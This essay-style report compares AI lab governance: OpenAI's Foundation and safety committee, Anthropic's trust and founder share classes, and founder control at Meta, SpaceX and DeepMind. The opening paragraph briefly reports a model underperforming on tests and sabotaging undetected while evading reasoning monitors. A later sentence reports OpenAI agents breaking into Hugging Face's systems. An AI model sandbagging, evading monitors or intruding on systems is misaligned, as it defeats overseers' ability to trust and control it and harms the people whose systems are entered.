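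OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports both good and bad results for Astra. Astra resisted misuse better than its predecessor and was more likely to stay within its authorised limits, but it was harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade the monitors that read its written reasoning, it could underperform on tests without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected.

The committee exists for launches like this one, but OpenAI did not mention the committee in the overview. Executives are supposed to brief it on major releases, so it presumably reviewed Astra and let the launch go ahead. Outsiders can't tell how long it had for the review, whether it saw the monitoring results early enough to act on them, or whether it asked for any of the added safeguards.

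The committee also had few written standards to apply. The Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, does not specify safeguards for models at the Critical level, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached it. Not For Private Gain objects that the company designated Astra as Critical without first adding them, and improvised the protections. The committee's power to go beyond the thresholds is most useful in that situation, but its members would have had to rely almost entirely on their own judgement.

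Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it failed the company's safety requirements. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* attributes the explanation to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and does not mention the committee. If executives made this decision on their own, it is some evidence against the argument's second premise, since people under pressure from investors gave up a product for safety. However, OpenAI was under close scrutiny because its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and a second such failure could easily have cost investors more than a cancelled release.

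### Doubts about the Foundation's independence

The most common criticism is that nearly the same people run both organisations. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors are also directors of the operating company, and the exceptions are Kolter and Christiano. The agreements required a second Foundation-only director within a year, and Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that graded OpenAI a year after the agreements, concluded that the company had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent.

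This overlap weakens the Foundation's power to remove the company's directors, because most of the people who hold that power would have to use it against themselves. In October 2025 the critic Robert Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory", telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is now some evidence that it has, at least through the committee. But the committee's other three members in 2025 were also company directors, and if all three are still members, they outnumber Kolter and Christiano.

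Several directors also have business ties that the basic argument is meant to rule out. Not For Private Gain counted six directors with such ties among the ten who were on the Foundation's board before Christiano joined. Bret Taylor, the chair, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. He also holds shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreements, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. D'Angelo sat on the safety committee when the agreements were signed, so under the mission-only rule he has to ignore his own interests as well as those of shareholders.

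Sharing directors has some merit because those who sit on both boards learn the company's plans early, while an entirely separate board might know only what executives chose to send it. The agreement with the California Attorney General also requires shared directors to take annual training on their duty to the mission, although one of the trainers is the company's own chief compliance officer. But Kolter and Christiano can attend the company's board meetings without being company directors, and if that works for them, it could work for more of their colleagues.

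Critics also doubt that the committee has enough help. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to support its oversight of the company. The Foundation had hired people to run its grant programmes but still had no chief executive. When a lawyer at the trial asked about safety research staff, Taylor said that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization".

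Taylor has a point, since a committee that built its own testing laboratory would be taking over the managers' job. But it could still use a few analysts who worked only for it, to read the full test results and tell busy directors which ones to ask about. Under the agreement, the Foundation's board can insist on having such people at the company's expense. If the committee really has none, the board apparently hasn't insisted. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. A year later, he was among those who signed Not For Private Gain's more worried assessment.

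It is also unclear which decisions the rules cover, because both the mission-only rule and the committee's approval right apply to "safety and security", a phrase OpenAI has not publicly defined. Kolter told O'Brien that it covers risks ranging from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health.

Other decisions are harder to classify, such as cutting the computing power for safety research or shortening a testing schedule to save money. If executives can label such a decision commercial, directors are free to weigh profit again and the committee may never see it. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The contract that gives the committee its approval right may settle some of these cases. OpenAI had to give a copy to California's attorney general but has not published it.

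A share offering would test the arrangement further. OpenAI's finance chief has told employees that it will be a public company in 2027 or sooner. The Foundation would formally remain in control, because the company cannot give new shareholders a vote on directors without the Foundation's approval. The committee's right to approve safety decisions looks less secure, because it rests on a contract between two organisations with mostly the same directors, who could agree to amend it. They would have to inform California, and either attorney general could then go to court. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that both the Foundation's powers and the committee's contract will survive the offering.

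### The annual report

The agreement with the California Attorney General requires the company to publish a report at least once a year showing progress towards its mission. The first should have appeared around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring, although the agreement gives no exact date. OpenAI does not seem to have published one by early December.

The agreement also specifies little about what the report must contain. A scholar of nonprofit accountability warns in Mint that a public benefit corporation's board decides which benefits and harms to report. OpenAI could therefore meet the requirement with a list of useful products and charitable grants.

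Not For Private Gain has asked for much more. It wants to know how the committee learned of safety incidents, what resources the committee has, and how OpenAI would keep its charter's promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It also wants OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee delayed releases. OpenAI could disclose this with little harm to itself, because both delays Kolter described happened before mid-May 2026 and the models involved are probably already on sale or abandoned.

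## Anthropic's trust and its founders' votes

The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in the company it controls and shares most of its directors with it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent, because its five trustees own no stake in the company. But the trustees' only power is to choose directors, and when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, it gave its founders votes that limit that power.

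### How the trust works

Anthropic's argument for the trust is based on externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who had no part in a transaction. Someone harmed by another person's use of a model, unlike a customer, has no contract to negotiate. In 2023 Anthropic argued that ordinary corporate governance serves outsiders worse as externalities grow, and that those of AI could be larger than any before. It expected the trustees to focus on extreme events rather than everyday business, for example by ensuring that executives have incentives to test future models for catastrophic risks rather than rush them to market.

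The trust first appeared in Anthropic's 2021 investment documents as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". The company then spent about two years revising it, with help from lawyers and law professors who looked for ways around it. It became a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. It shares Anthropic's aim of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

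If a trust has no beneficiaries, someone else must be able to go to court when the trustees ignore its purpose. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that this right belongs to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Those investors could therefore sue the trustees for neglecting humanity's interests, which a member of the public apparently could not do.

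Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviews. Under the 2023 rules, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The company's influence over the membership should therefore fade, although a first group sympathetic to the company could keep choosing similar people.

The trust's power over the board comes from a single Class T share, which it can't sell and which carries no right to the company's profits. At first the share let the trust elect one of five directors. Anthropic planned for that number to grow with time and with the money it raised, reaching a majority within four years. It phased in this power because it thought a young company works better with fewer people to consult, and because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested design. The trust's appointees became a majority in April 2026, but apparently for only a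 few weeks, because Jay Kreps left the board on 22 May, leaving three trust appointees among six directors.

After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME. A company spokesperson gave a formal reason in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, saying that the trust can't dismiss Anthropic employees. But Anthropic's directors can dismiss a chief executive, as OpenAI's did. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a similar crisis was possible.

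The trustees also cannot halt a release, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can. Anthropic must notify them of certain actions that could significantly alter the company, whereas OpenAI needs its Foundation's written approval for several such changes. The trustees can also advise Anthropic, and reportedly did so on the limited rollout of Mythos, a model it offers only to approved organisations. Such advice is probably most useful when executives are still undecided.

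### Five classes of share

Anthropic published its preliminary prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. It also released its earlier confidential drafts. A lawyer who compared them in The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) found that the first draft gave the founders no special share and that Anthropic added one during the review. The final share structure has five classes.

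| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and founders and staff as individuals | One per share | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general shareholder matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects the Class T directors, generally no other votes | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on limited matters | None |
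| N | Google, Amazon and Anthropic's public benefit fund | None unless the law requires it | Yes |

Class N shares let large partners such as Google own much of Anthropic without voting on how a competitor is run. The shares generally convert to Class A when their owner sells them to an unconnected buyer. The public benefit fund, to which Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock, also doesn't vote.

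On general matters, the Class F share carries 50.1% of the total vote, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which cites the final prospectus. Its number of votes therefore rises as Anthropic issues more Class A shares. If the Class A shares had 1,000 votes in total, the Class F share would have about 1,004. If Anthropic then issued Class A shares with another 1,000 votes, the Class F share would have about 2,008. The founders therefore keep their majority on these matters even when new investors dilute their economic stake.

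The seven members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the 50.1% share. Most decisions need a simple majority, though some need more than four votes. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four members can therefore usually direct the share, so the chief executive needs at least three colleagues to agree with him.

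The founders also own Class A shares, which they can vote however they like. Financial Express puts each founder's individual holding at 1.6% of the total vote after the offering. If all seven voted the same way, they would have about 61% of the votes on general matters.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share generally follows the other voters. For example, if only six founders remained and they split three against three, while holders of Class A shares voted 70% in favour of a proposal, 70% of the Class F votes would also go in favour. The Legal 500's lawyer admired this rule for letting the public break ties, though the founders own about 22% of the Class A shares and their individual votes presumably count too.

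The founders' control has no expiry date, but it ends if too many of them leave. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. Class E shares disappear at the same time. The ordinary shareholders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. But the board would split into three groups serving three-year terms, so a hostile investor could not replace every director at one annual meeting.

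### The seven seats

Anthropic states in the filing that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors. Most accounts of the offering are less precise and describe the trust as choosing a majority of the board. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* describes an important exception covered by the word "generally".

The trust alone controls three of the seven board seats. Judging by who remained after Kreps left, their holders are probably Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and former White House official Chris Liddell. The trustees can replace any of the three without anyone else's approval.

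Shareholders elect another three directors. In May these were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, who works for an investment firm. Anthropic had created a seat in 2023 so that its newer investors would always be represented on the board. The founders now have 50.1% of the vote, so they can choose all three directors, even if none of them represents investors.

The trust and the founders can each fill three of the board's seven seats on their own. The trust nominates the seventh director, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, to appoint or remove that person. La Nación notes that this director could break a tie.

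If the trustees wanted to remove the chief executive, they could replace their three directors with people who agreed, but they would still need a fourth vote. If the seventh director supported the chief executive, the trustees could not replace that director without the nominating committee's agreement. If the seventh seat were empty, the committee could keep rejecting nominees, leaving the board split three to three. The chief executive would survive a tied vote unless he recused himself. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, warns more generally in La Nación that trustees who disagree with the board may be unable to remove a majority of it.

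The arrangement limits the founders too. They can block a nominee but can't choose one, and they need the trust's agreement to remove the seventh director once she is seated. She may be the most independent person on the board, provided both sides are willing to accept her in the first place.

The founders' influence over the nominating committee depends on an exemption in stock exchange rules. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", roughly one in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect most of the board, according to a Reuters report in The Standard and UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, although the Legal 500's lawyer attributes the status to the founders' share. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela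 Amodei on the committee. If the trust is the reason for the exemption, its power over the board allows an executive to sit on the committee that can veto its seventh director.

The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, so the trust probably chose both. Neither is an executive or founder of Anthropic, and Narasimhan runs a company whose products a regulator can reject after years of testing. But the committee has no AI researchers, while OpenAI's now has two. If Anthropic's safety staff and executives disagreed about a technical result, the two directors would need help from someone who understood the result and didn't report to either side.

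The trustees can't have a financial stake in the company, but the directors they choose can. Hastings holds 9,410 shares through stock awards, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million worth in the offering. Financial Express also mentions a proposed $3 million purchase involving Liddell. These interests are much smaller than the founders' holdings of roughly 240 million shares each, and Hastings can't take back money in the charitable fund. Still, the directors who vote on the company's decisions are less free of financial interest than the trustees, though ordinary board practice treats director shareholdings as a good thing.

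### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic included ways to change the trust when it created it, and *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

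Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe". It reasoned that nobody gets such a design right at the first attempt, and that investors needed protection from serious failures by the trustees. It set the required supermajority to rise as the trust gained power, expecting that the design would need fewer fixes by then and that more would be at stake.

Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic had not shown publicly that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, partly because the terms for overruling it were secret. This was a strong objection at the time. If overruling the trustees required the consent of 90% of stockholders, they would be protected against almost anything except a disaster, but at 60% a few large investors might be able to overrule them. The threshold would also affect how a trustee decided whether to oppose the company, even if stockholders never voted.

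Others saw the failsafe as a strength. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that argued Anthropic's structure was preferable to OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors could end the trust, presumably because a known way out with a high threshold may be safer than an informal one. The article also quotes a concern that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen its 2025 agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price.

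The offering changed who could overrule the trust. Under the final prospectus, the terms for amending the Class T share are separate from the rule that gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on general matters. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who reviewed the October filing in detail, concluded that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' support. The failsafe protected outside investors against the trustees in 2023, but on his reading it now lets insiders overrule the trustees, and public shareholders matter much less.

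Employees have a say over the trust through their Class E shares, whose votes are almost entirely in proportion to the stock each employee has pledged to charity. That may favour people who care about the company's purpose. But employees also work for the founders, and many chose Anthropic because they trusted them. At OpenAI in 2023, employees with valuable shares helped to bring back the chief executive the board had fired. If Anthropic's employees behaved the same way, the trustees would lose the vote in the kind of conflict the trust was created for.

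The founders probably did not force these changes on the trustees. By April 2026 at the latest, the route that needed only the trustees and directors was no longer available. If the founders' veto over the seventh seat was new, either the trustees accepted it or a supermajority of stockholders overrode them. Acceptance seems more likely, since a public fight with the trust just before a share offering would have alarmed investors. The trustees may have preferred sharing power with founders they knew to facing public shareholders with only their own powers.

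### Anthropic's case for having both

Anthropic told investors that its seven co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Founders also control Meta and SpaceX, but one person dominates at each, while Anthropic's arrangement requires at least four people to agree. All seven co-founders worked together at OpenAI before starting Anthropic, and none has left Anthropic since.

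The trust and the founders protect different parts of the board. With the trust alone, public shareholders would elect the remaining directors and could use those seats to press for faster releases or a sale of the company. With the founders' share, an investor could buy every Class A share on the market and still be unable to win a seat. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that the structure would make unwanted mergers and takeover offers more difficult. A supporter would see this as the purpose of the design, since a buyer could otherwise acquire the company and its models and drop the safety commitments.

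Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the danger. Twitter's directors might have considered Musk a bad person to run a public forum, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh other interests too. At Anthropic, disappointed shareholders also could not vote the directors out for refusing such an offer.

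Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust fails. If the Class T share passed to someone not bound by the trust's mission, the directors would still have to follow provisions about the company's public benefit purpose. Their duty would formally remain, but nobody would be left to choose directors who took it seriously.

This case is strongest on protection against outsiders. It is weaker on the danger from the founders themselves, who might believe, for example, that only Anthropic can be trusted to build the most powerful systems and that it must therefore build them first. The founders are among the company's largest individual shareholders. They have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, which reduces what they personally gain from a risky release, but people who expect to do good with their money can still want more of it. By the standard that justified the trust,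 the founders should not be able to block its seventh director.

### Safety knowledge and the meaning of public benefit

Mowshowitz argues that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The backgrounds of the first five trustees give his view some support. Paul Christiano was the only one whose main work was technical AI safety research. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with long experience of national security. Two others led organisations concerned with health and poverty in developing countries, and one of them, Neil "Buddy" Shah, now chairs the trust.

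Choosing directors mostly means judging people, and someone who has run a large charity may be better at that than an alignment researcher. It is harder for the trustees to judge later whether the directors they chose are doing well. A diligent board can still accept a weak argument that a model is safe, and trustees who can't see that the argument is weak will have no reason to replace the directors.

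The trustees have so far favoured directors with experience in business and government, much as OpenAI has. If Hastings, Narasimhan and Liddell are indeed the trust's directors, a body designed to be independent of financial interests has chosen the sort of people whom supporters of ordinary board practice would recommend. These are respectable choices, but they make the trust's contribution harder to see, because shareholders might well have elected the same three.

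Critics also doubt that anyone can hold Anthropic to its stated purpose. The company's directors largely decide what benefits humanity and how to measure it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told La Nación that people inside the "Silicon Valley bubble" sincerely believe they are doing good and may not ask the right questions. She expects the test to come when public benefit becomes costly, perhaps because competitors, including Chinese developers of open models, attract customers by imposing fewer restrictions.

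Anthropic's warnings to investors are less revealing than they sound. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) counts 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose" in the prospectus, alongside a statement that the company can't assure anyone it will achieve that purpose. Anthropic also warned that its purpose might lead it to give up profitable opportunities. Companies put warnings like these in a prospectus so that shareholders can't sue them for breaking a promise.

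Mowshowitz's more serious complaint is that Anthropic played down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The company later delayed its next training run, which is some evidence against him. But Dario Amodei announced that delay, and outsiders can't tell whether the trustees had asked for it or would have objected if he had gone ahead with the run.

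Gadinis thinks the stock market listing itself may help, because a public company has to disclose more and answer more questions. He is probably right that outsiders will learn more about Anthropic, but most of the questions will come from shareholders, who have less reason to ask about harm to outsiders.

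## The case for founder control

Supporters of founder control see an advantage in the arrangement at Meta and SpaceX, where a single founder controls the vote at each company. Anthropic's seven founders, by contrast, have to agree among themselves before they can use their 50.1% of the vote. Supporters argue that investors judge a company every quarter, while AI may take decades to pay off. A chief executive whom shareholders can remove will struggle to spend heavily on something with no early return, or to hold back a product after a rival has launched a similar one. A founder with secure votes can do both, and can decide within a day. Supporters add that when one person makes the decisions, it is clear who is responsible for mistakes.

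Meta's directors defend the company's high-vote shares mainly by arguing that these shares let the board and managers focus on the long term (*Proxy Statement*, 2026).

Founders who control their companies do have this freedom. Reality Labs, Meta's division for headsets and smart glasses, accounted for 18% of the company's costs in 2025, or about $21 billion, and few chief executives could spend that much for years on an unproven product. Musk's companies can also move very fast. SpaceX reports that its AI division brought one cluster of computers online in 122 days and another in 91. A new data centre usually takes about two years, although the division saved time by reusing existing buildings.

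Both examples are about building things, though, and a founder can use the same freedom to be careless. Anthropic is a better example of restraint. According to The Straits Times, it chose not to develop image and video generators so that it could put its computing power towards research and safety.

### Zuckerberg's votes at Meta

Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls 60% of the votes, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). His Class B shares carry ten votes each and ordinary shares carry one. Out of every 100 shares, his 13 have 130 votes and the other 87 have 87. A founder with ten-vote shares needs only slightly more than 9% of a company to outvote everyone else, so Zuckerberg could sell more than a quarter of his stake and still choose the whole board.

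Meta counts eleven of its twelve directors as independent, but all eleven need Mark Zuckerberg's votes more than any other shareholder's. In May 2026 shareholders re-elected John Elkann with 82.7% of the vote, although he had attended less than 75% of the previous year's board and committee meetings. The newsletter post *Meta AGM Results* recalculated the result without Zuckerberg's shares and put Elkann's support at 44.6%.

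Meta reorganised its board committees in 2025. An audit and privacy committee now covers the accounts, privacy, legal compliance and the use of data in AI, while a risk and strategy committee covers the main strategic risks to the business. Meta's summary of the committees' work does not mention dangerous model capabilities. The purpose clause in the *Audit & Risk Oversight Committee Charter*, which probably predates the change, refers only to "certain risk exposures". Robert Kimmitt, the lead independent director, told shareholders that the board had overseen AI strategy, which he described in terms of talent, products, frontier models and infrastructure.

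Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 and no bonus, so he can ignore the share price. His senior executives have more reason to watch it, because in March 2026 Meta offered them share awards worth up to about $900 million, which pay out in full only if the company's market value reaches $9 trillion by 2031. Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026), which urged investors to back a proposal on pay, notes that none of Meta's executive pay depends on a measurable child safety target.

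### Musk's votes at SpaceX

Musk had 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before the 2026 share offering. About a fifth of all the votes came from 1.3 billion restricted shares, including those tied to the Mars colony, which he can vote before earning them.

Only SpaceX's Class B shareholders can remove Elon Musk, so pension funds complained that "as a mathematical matter" he would have to vote against himself to be removed (Fortune, 2026). The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called this removal rule "not common" in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. Shareholders may also find it hard to sue because the company's rules send some disputes to arbitration, according to Reuters reporter Wang.

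SpaceX planned two board committees, and neither has AI safety among its listed duties. The audit committee oversees compliance with the law, so it might examine safety where a law such as California's SB 53 sets specific requirements. One of the three members of the pay and nominations committee, Antonio Gracias, runs an investment firm that leases computing equipment to an xAI subsidiary under contracts worth about $20 billion. SpaceX does not count him as independent, but it can put him on the committee because it is a controlled company.

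Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. It reportedly gave up that status by May 2024, while he was suing OpenAI over its move towards profit. The change may have made little practical difference, because the public can do little to enforce that status. But Musk apparently did not have to persuade anyone comparable to the attorneys general in OpenAI's case.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

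Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Alphabet's founders, have voting control of the company, but Demis Hassabis and his co-founders started its AI laboratory, DeepMind, as a separate business. A hired chief executive, Sundar Pichai, runs Alphabet. DeepMind had its own board before Google bought it (Luke Nosek, now a SpaceX director, was a member). Today it is a unit of Google with no independent board, and Alphabet's audit committee handles AI as part of general risk.

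DeepMind's founders spent years trying to regain some independence from Google. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching, and they proposed, among other things, a legal structure used by nonprofits. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the effort was over, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), which excerpts a Wall Street Journal report. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. The Verge identifies this board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council.

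DeepMind told The Verge that it had explored different structures over the years and had both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support, but it gave no reason for the failure. The most likely explanation is that Google had little to gain. It already owned DeepMind, and a nonprofit structure would have weakened its control over technology it hoped to turn into products. DeepMind's founders had sold their company, so they could only try to persuade Google.

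High-vote shares protect whoever holds them, whether or not that person understands the technology. At Alphabet, the people who knew the most about the AI wanted outside limits on corporate control and did not get them. This is a problem for the argument that founders should have control because they understand what they have built.

In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chairman. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time to start a public benefit corporation. He told The New York Times that his new company might make decisions "not necessarily" in its pure financial interest. Page and Brin have enough votes to resist most investor pressure, but Dean still expected more freedom elsewhere.

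### Safety proposals and the founders' votes

Shareholders can put proposals to a company's annual meeting, and those on safety usually ask for a report. The votes are generally advisory, so a board can ignore a proposal that passes, but directors find it awkward to ignore a majority. High-vote shares can spare them that awkwardness by keeping a proposal from winning a majority.

Proxy Impact calculates that proposals on child safety won 56%, 57%, 54% and 59% of the votes of Meta's independent shareholders from 2021 to 2024. All four failed because of Zuckerberg's votes. A 2024 proposal asked Meta and Alphabet to report each year on the risk that generative AI would spread false information. It won 56.3% of the independent vote at Meta and 45.7% at Alphabet, according to Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024). Support at Meta was 16.7% when insiders'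 votes were included, according to Open MIC's *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META*.

The results from May 2026 are less favourable to the critics. The table gives the official results for four proposals and the newsletter's estimates of the results without Zuckerberg's shares, assuming he voted against all four. The official results match the vote counts in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

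| Proposal at Meta, May 2026 | Support, all votes | Support without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on linking executives' pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

Meta's other shareholders overwhelmingly wanted more power, but most opposed each of the three proposals about AI or child safety. Some may have cared about child safety but disliked tying pay to it. Still, Zuckerberg's votes did not decide those three results, and Meta would not necessarily be more careful if it answered to its ordinary shareholders.

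### Meta's settlement over children's safety

On 26 August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The states had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about the harm. The California Attorney General was among those who sued. Meta denied all wrongdoing, as Scientific American reports.

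Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large social media companies adopt similar protections (Washington Examiner, *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*). A separate deal with Texas brings the total to roughly $18 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). Meta also agreed to set daily time limits that teenagers cannot turn off, block night-time use by default and mute notifications during school hours (Meta, 2026). A federal judge approved the main settlement (China Daily, *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit*, 2026).

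The Straits Times connects the settlement to Meta's years of resisting shareholders who raised the issue. Nobody can know whether the company would have avoided the lawsuit if Zuckerberg had listened to them, since Meta could have published the figures they wanted and changed nothing. At best, yearly figures would have given directors something specific to ask about, and bad figures would have been hard to explain away.

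Investors were not always more alert than the founder either. Three weeks before the May vote, Proxy Impact warned them that Meta faced more than 2,400 lawsuits and that a court had ruled its insurers did not have to defend it against such claims. Most still voted against the proposal on pay. They may have judged that Meta could afford the cost. Spread over a decade, $18 billion is about $1.8 billion a year, or roughly 2% of Meta's 2025 operating income.

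The settlement also weakens the claim that a founder is held accountable for the results. Zuckerberg had to testify in a separate trial in New Mexico, where a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. But he keeps his job, and Meta pays the $18 billion. Because he owns 13% of the shares, he bears about $2.3 billion of that, and the other shareholders bear the rest.

### When the founder is wrong

Voting control that protects a founder from impatient investors also protects him from anyone who notices he is making a mistake. Directors can warn him, and employees can object or resign, but none of them can make him stop.

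Proxy Impact, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Meta loosened the safeguards on its chatbots to attract more use, and that Zuckerberg overruled staff who objected. Journalists then found the chatbots taking part in sexual roleplay with users who had identified themselves as minors. If this account is right, Meta's staff saw the danger in time, but Zuckerberg had the final say, and correction had to come from outside, after the harm. Relying on outside correction is slow and harmful with a social network, and it might come too late with a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

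Musk once accepted much of this objection, although nobody can overturn him at SpaceX. In 2024 he wrote that he wanted enough voting power at Tesla to be influential, "but not so much that I can’t be overturned".

Defenders reply that every arrangement gives someone the last word, and that trustees and shareholders make mistakes too. The May votes at Meta support the point about shareholders. Defenders can also argue that a founder usually has more of his own wealth at risk than a hired executive does. That is truer of Musk, who holds about half of SpaceX's shares, than of Zuckerberg, but neither man's stake gives him a financial reason to consider harm to people outside the company. Finally, they can argue that founders remain subject to the law, and that the states eventually forced Meta to change. This is a good reply, although it relies on outside authorities to do what the board could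 not.

One compromise would let founders keep their extra votes for a limited time. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected that SpaceX's high-vote shares have no such limit and lose their extra votes only when the owner transfers them. It noted that a growing share of companies with unequal votes now set an expiry date, which shareholders can vote to extend. An expiry date would protect a young company from its investors while still letting them remove a founder later. At an AI laboratory, however, it would pass control to public shareholders, and Meta's have recently shown much more interest in their own voting rights than in safety.

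## The case that no company board can carry this responsibility

People who favour experienced directors, independent trustees or founders all assume that someone inside the company can turn down money when safety requires it. A fourth group doubts this, and two of its best-known members served on OpenAI's board. Tasha McCauley joined in 2018, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, joined in 2021. They hoped the company's unusual governance could become a model for others. Both voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023 and left the board after he returned. Six months later, in an essay for The Economist titled *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called for regulation.

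Toner still holds this view. In November 2026 she told The Verge's podcast Decoder that she would vote the same way again. She added that people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026).

Put together, the group's claims make an argument in five steps:

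1. Training the most capable models costs more than donations can cover, so laboratories depend on investors and large suppliers.
2. Investors profit when the company moves fast, and so do employees who own shares.
3. A board that slows the company down may lose its funding, its researchers or its own seats, and rivals gain what it loses.
4. Internal governance therefore gives way whenever safety is expensive.
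5. Society needs binding rules from outside the company.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments over time. In their explanation, a bidder tries to take over a responsible company and raise its profits by running it less responsibly. For example, the bid might be $10 a share above the market price, and a woman with one share might be willing to give up $1,000 to prevent the harm. If her share has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the outcome, the harm counts for only one cent in her decision, so she sells. Other shareholders reason the same way, and the bid succeeds even if most of them wanted it to fail. Directors who expect this raise profits themselves before a bidder can.

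No bidder could do this today at Meta, SpaceX or Anthropic without the founders' consent. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that AI companies can drift without any takeover. The pressure comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who have a large claim on future profits and are hard to replace. An unhappy shareholder can only sell or complain, but a research team can leave for a competitor, and a cloud provider can stop supplying computing power. Altman once said that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work. On this account, OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from ordinary shareholders and then gave shares to employees and suppliers with far more leverage.

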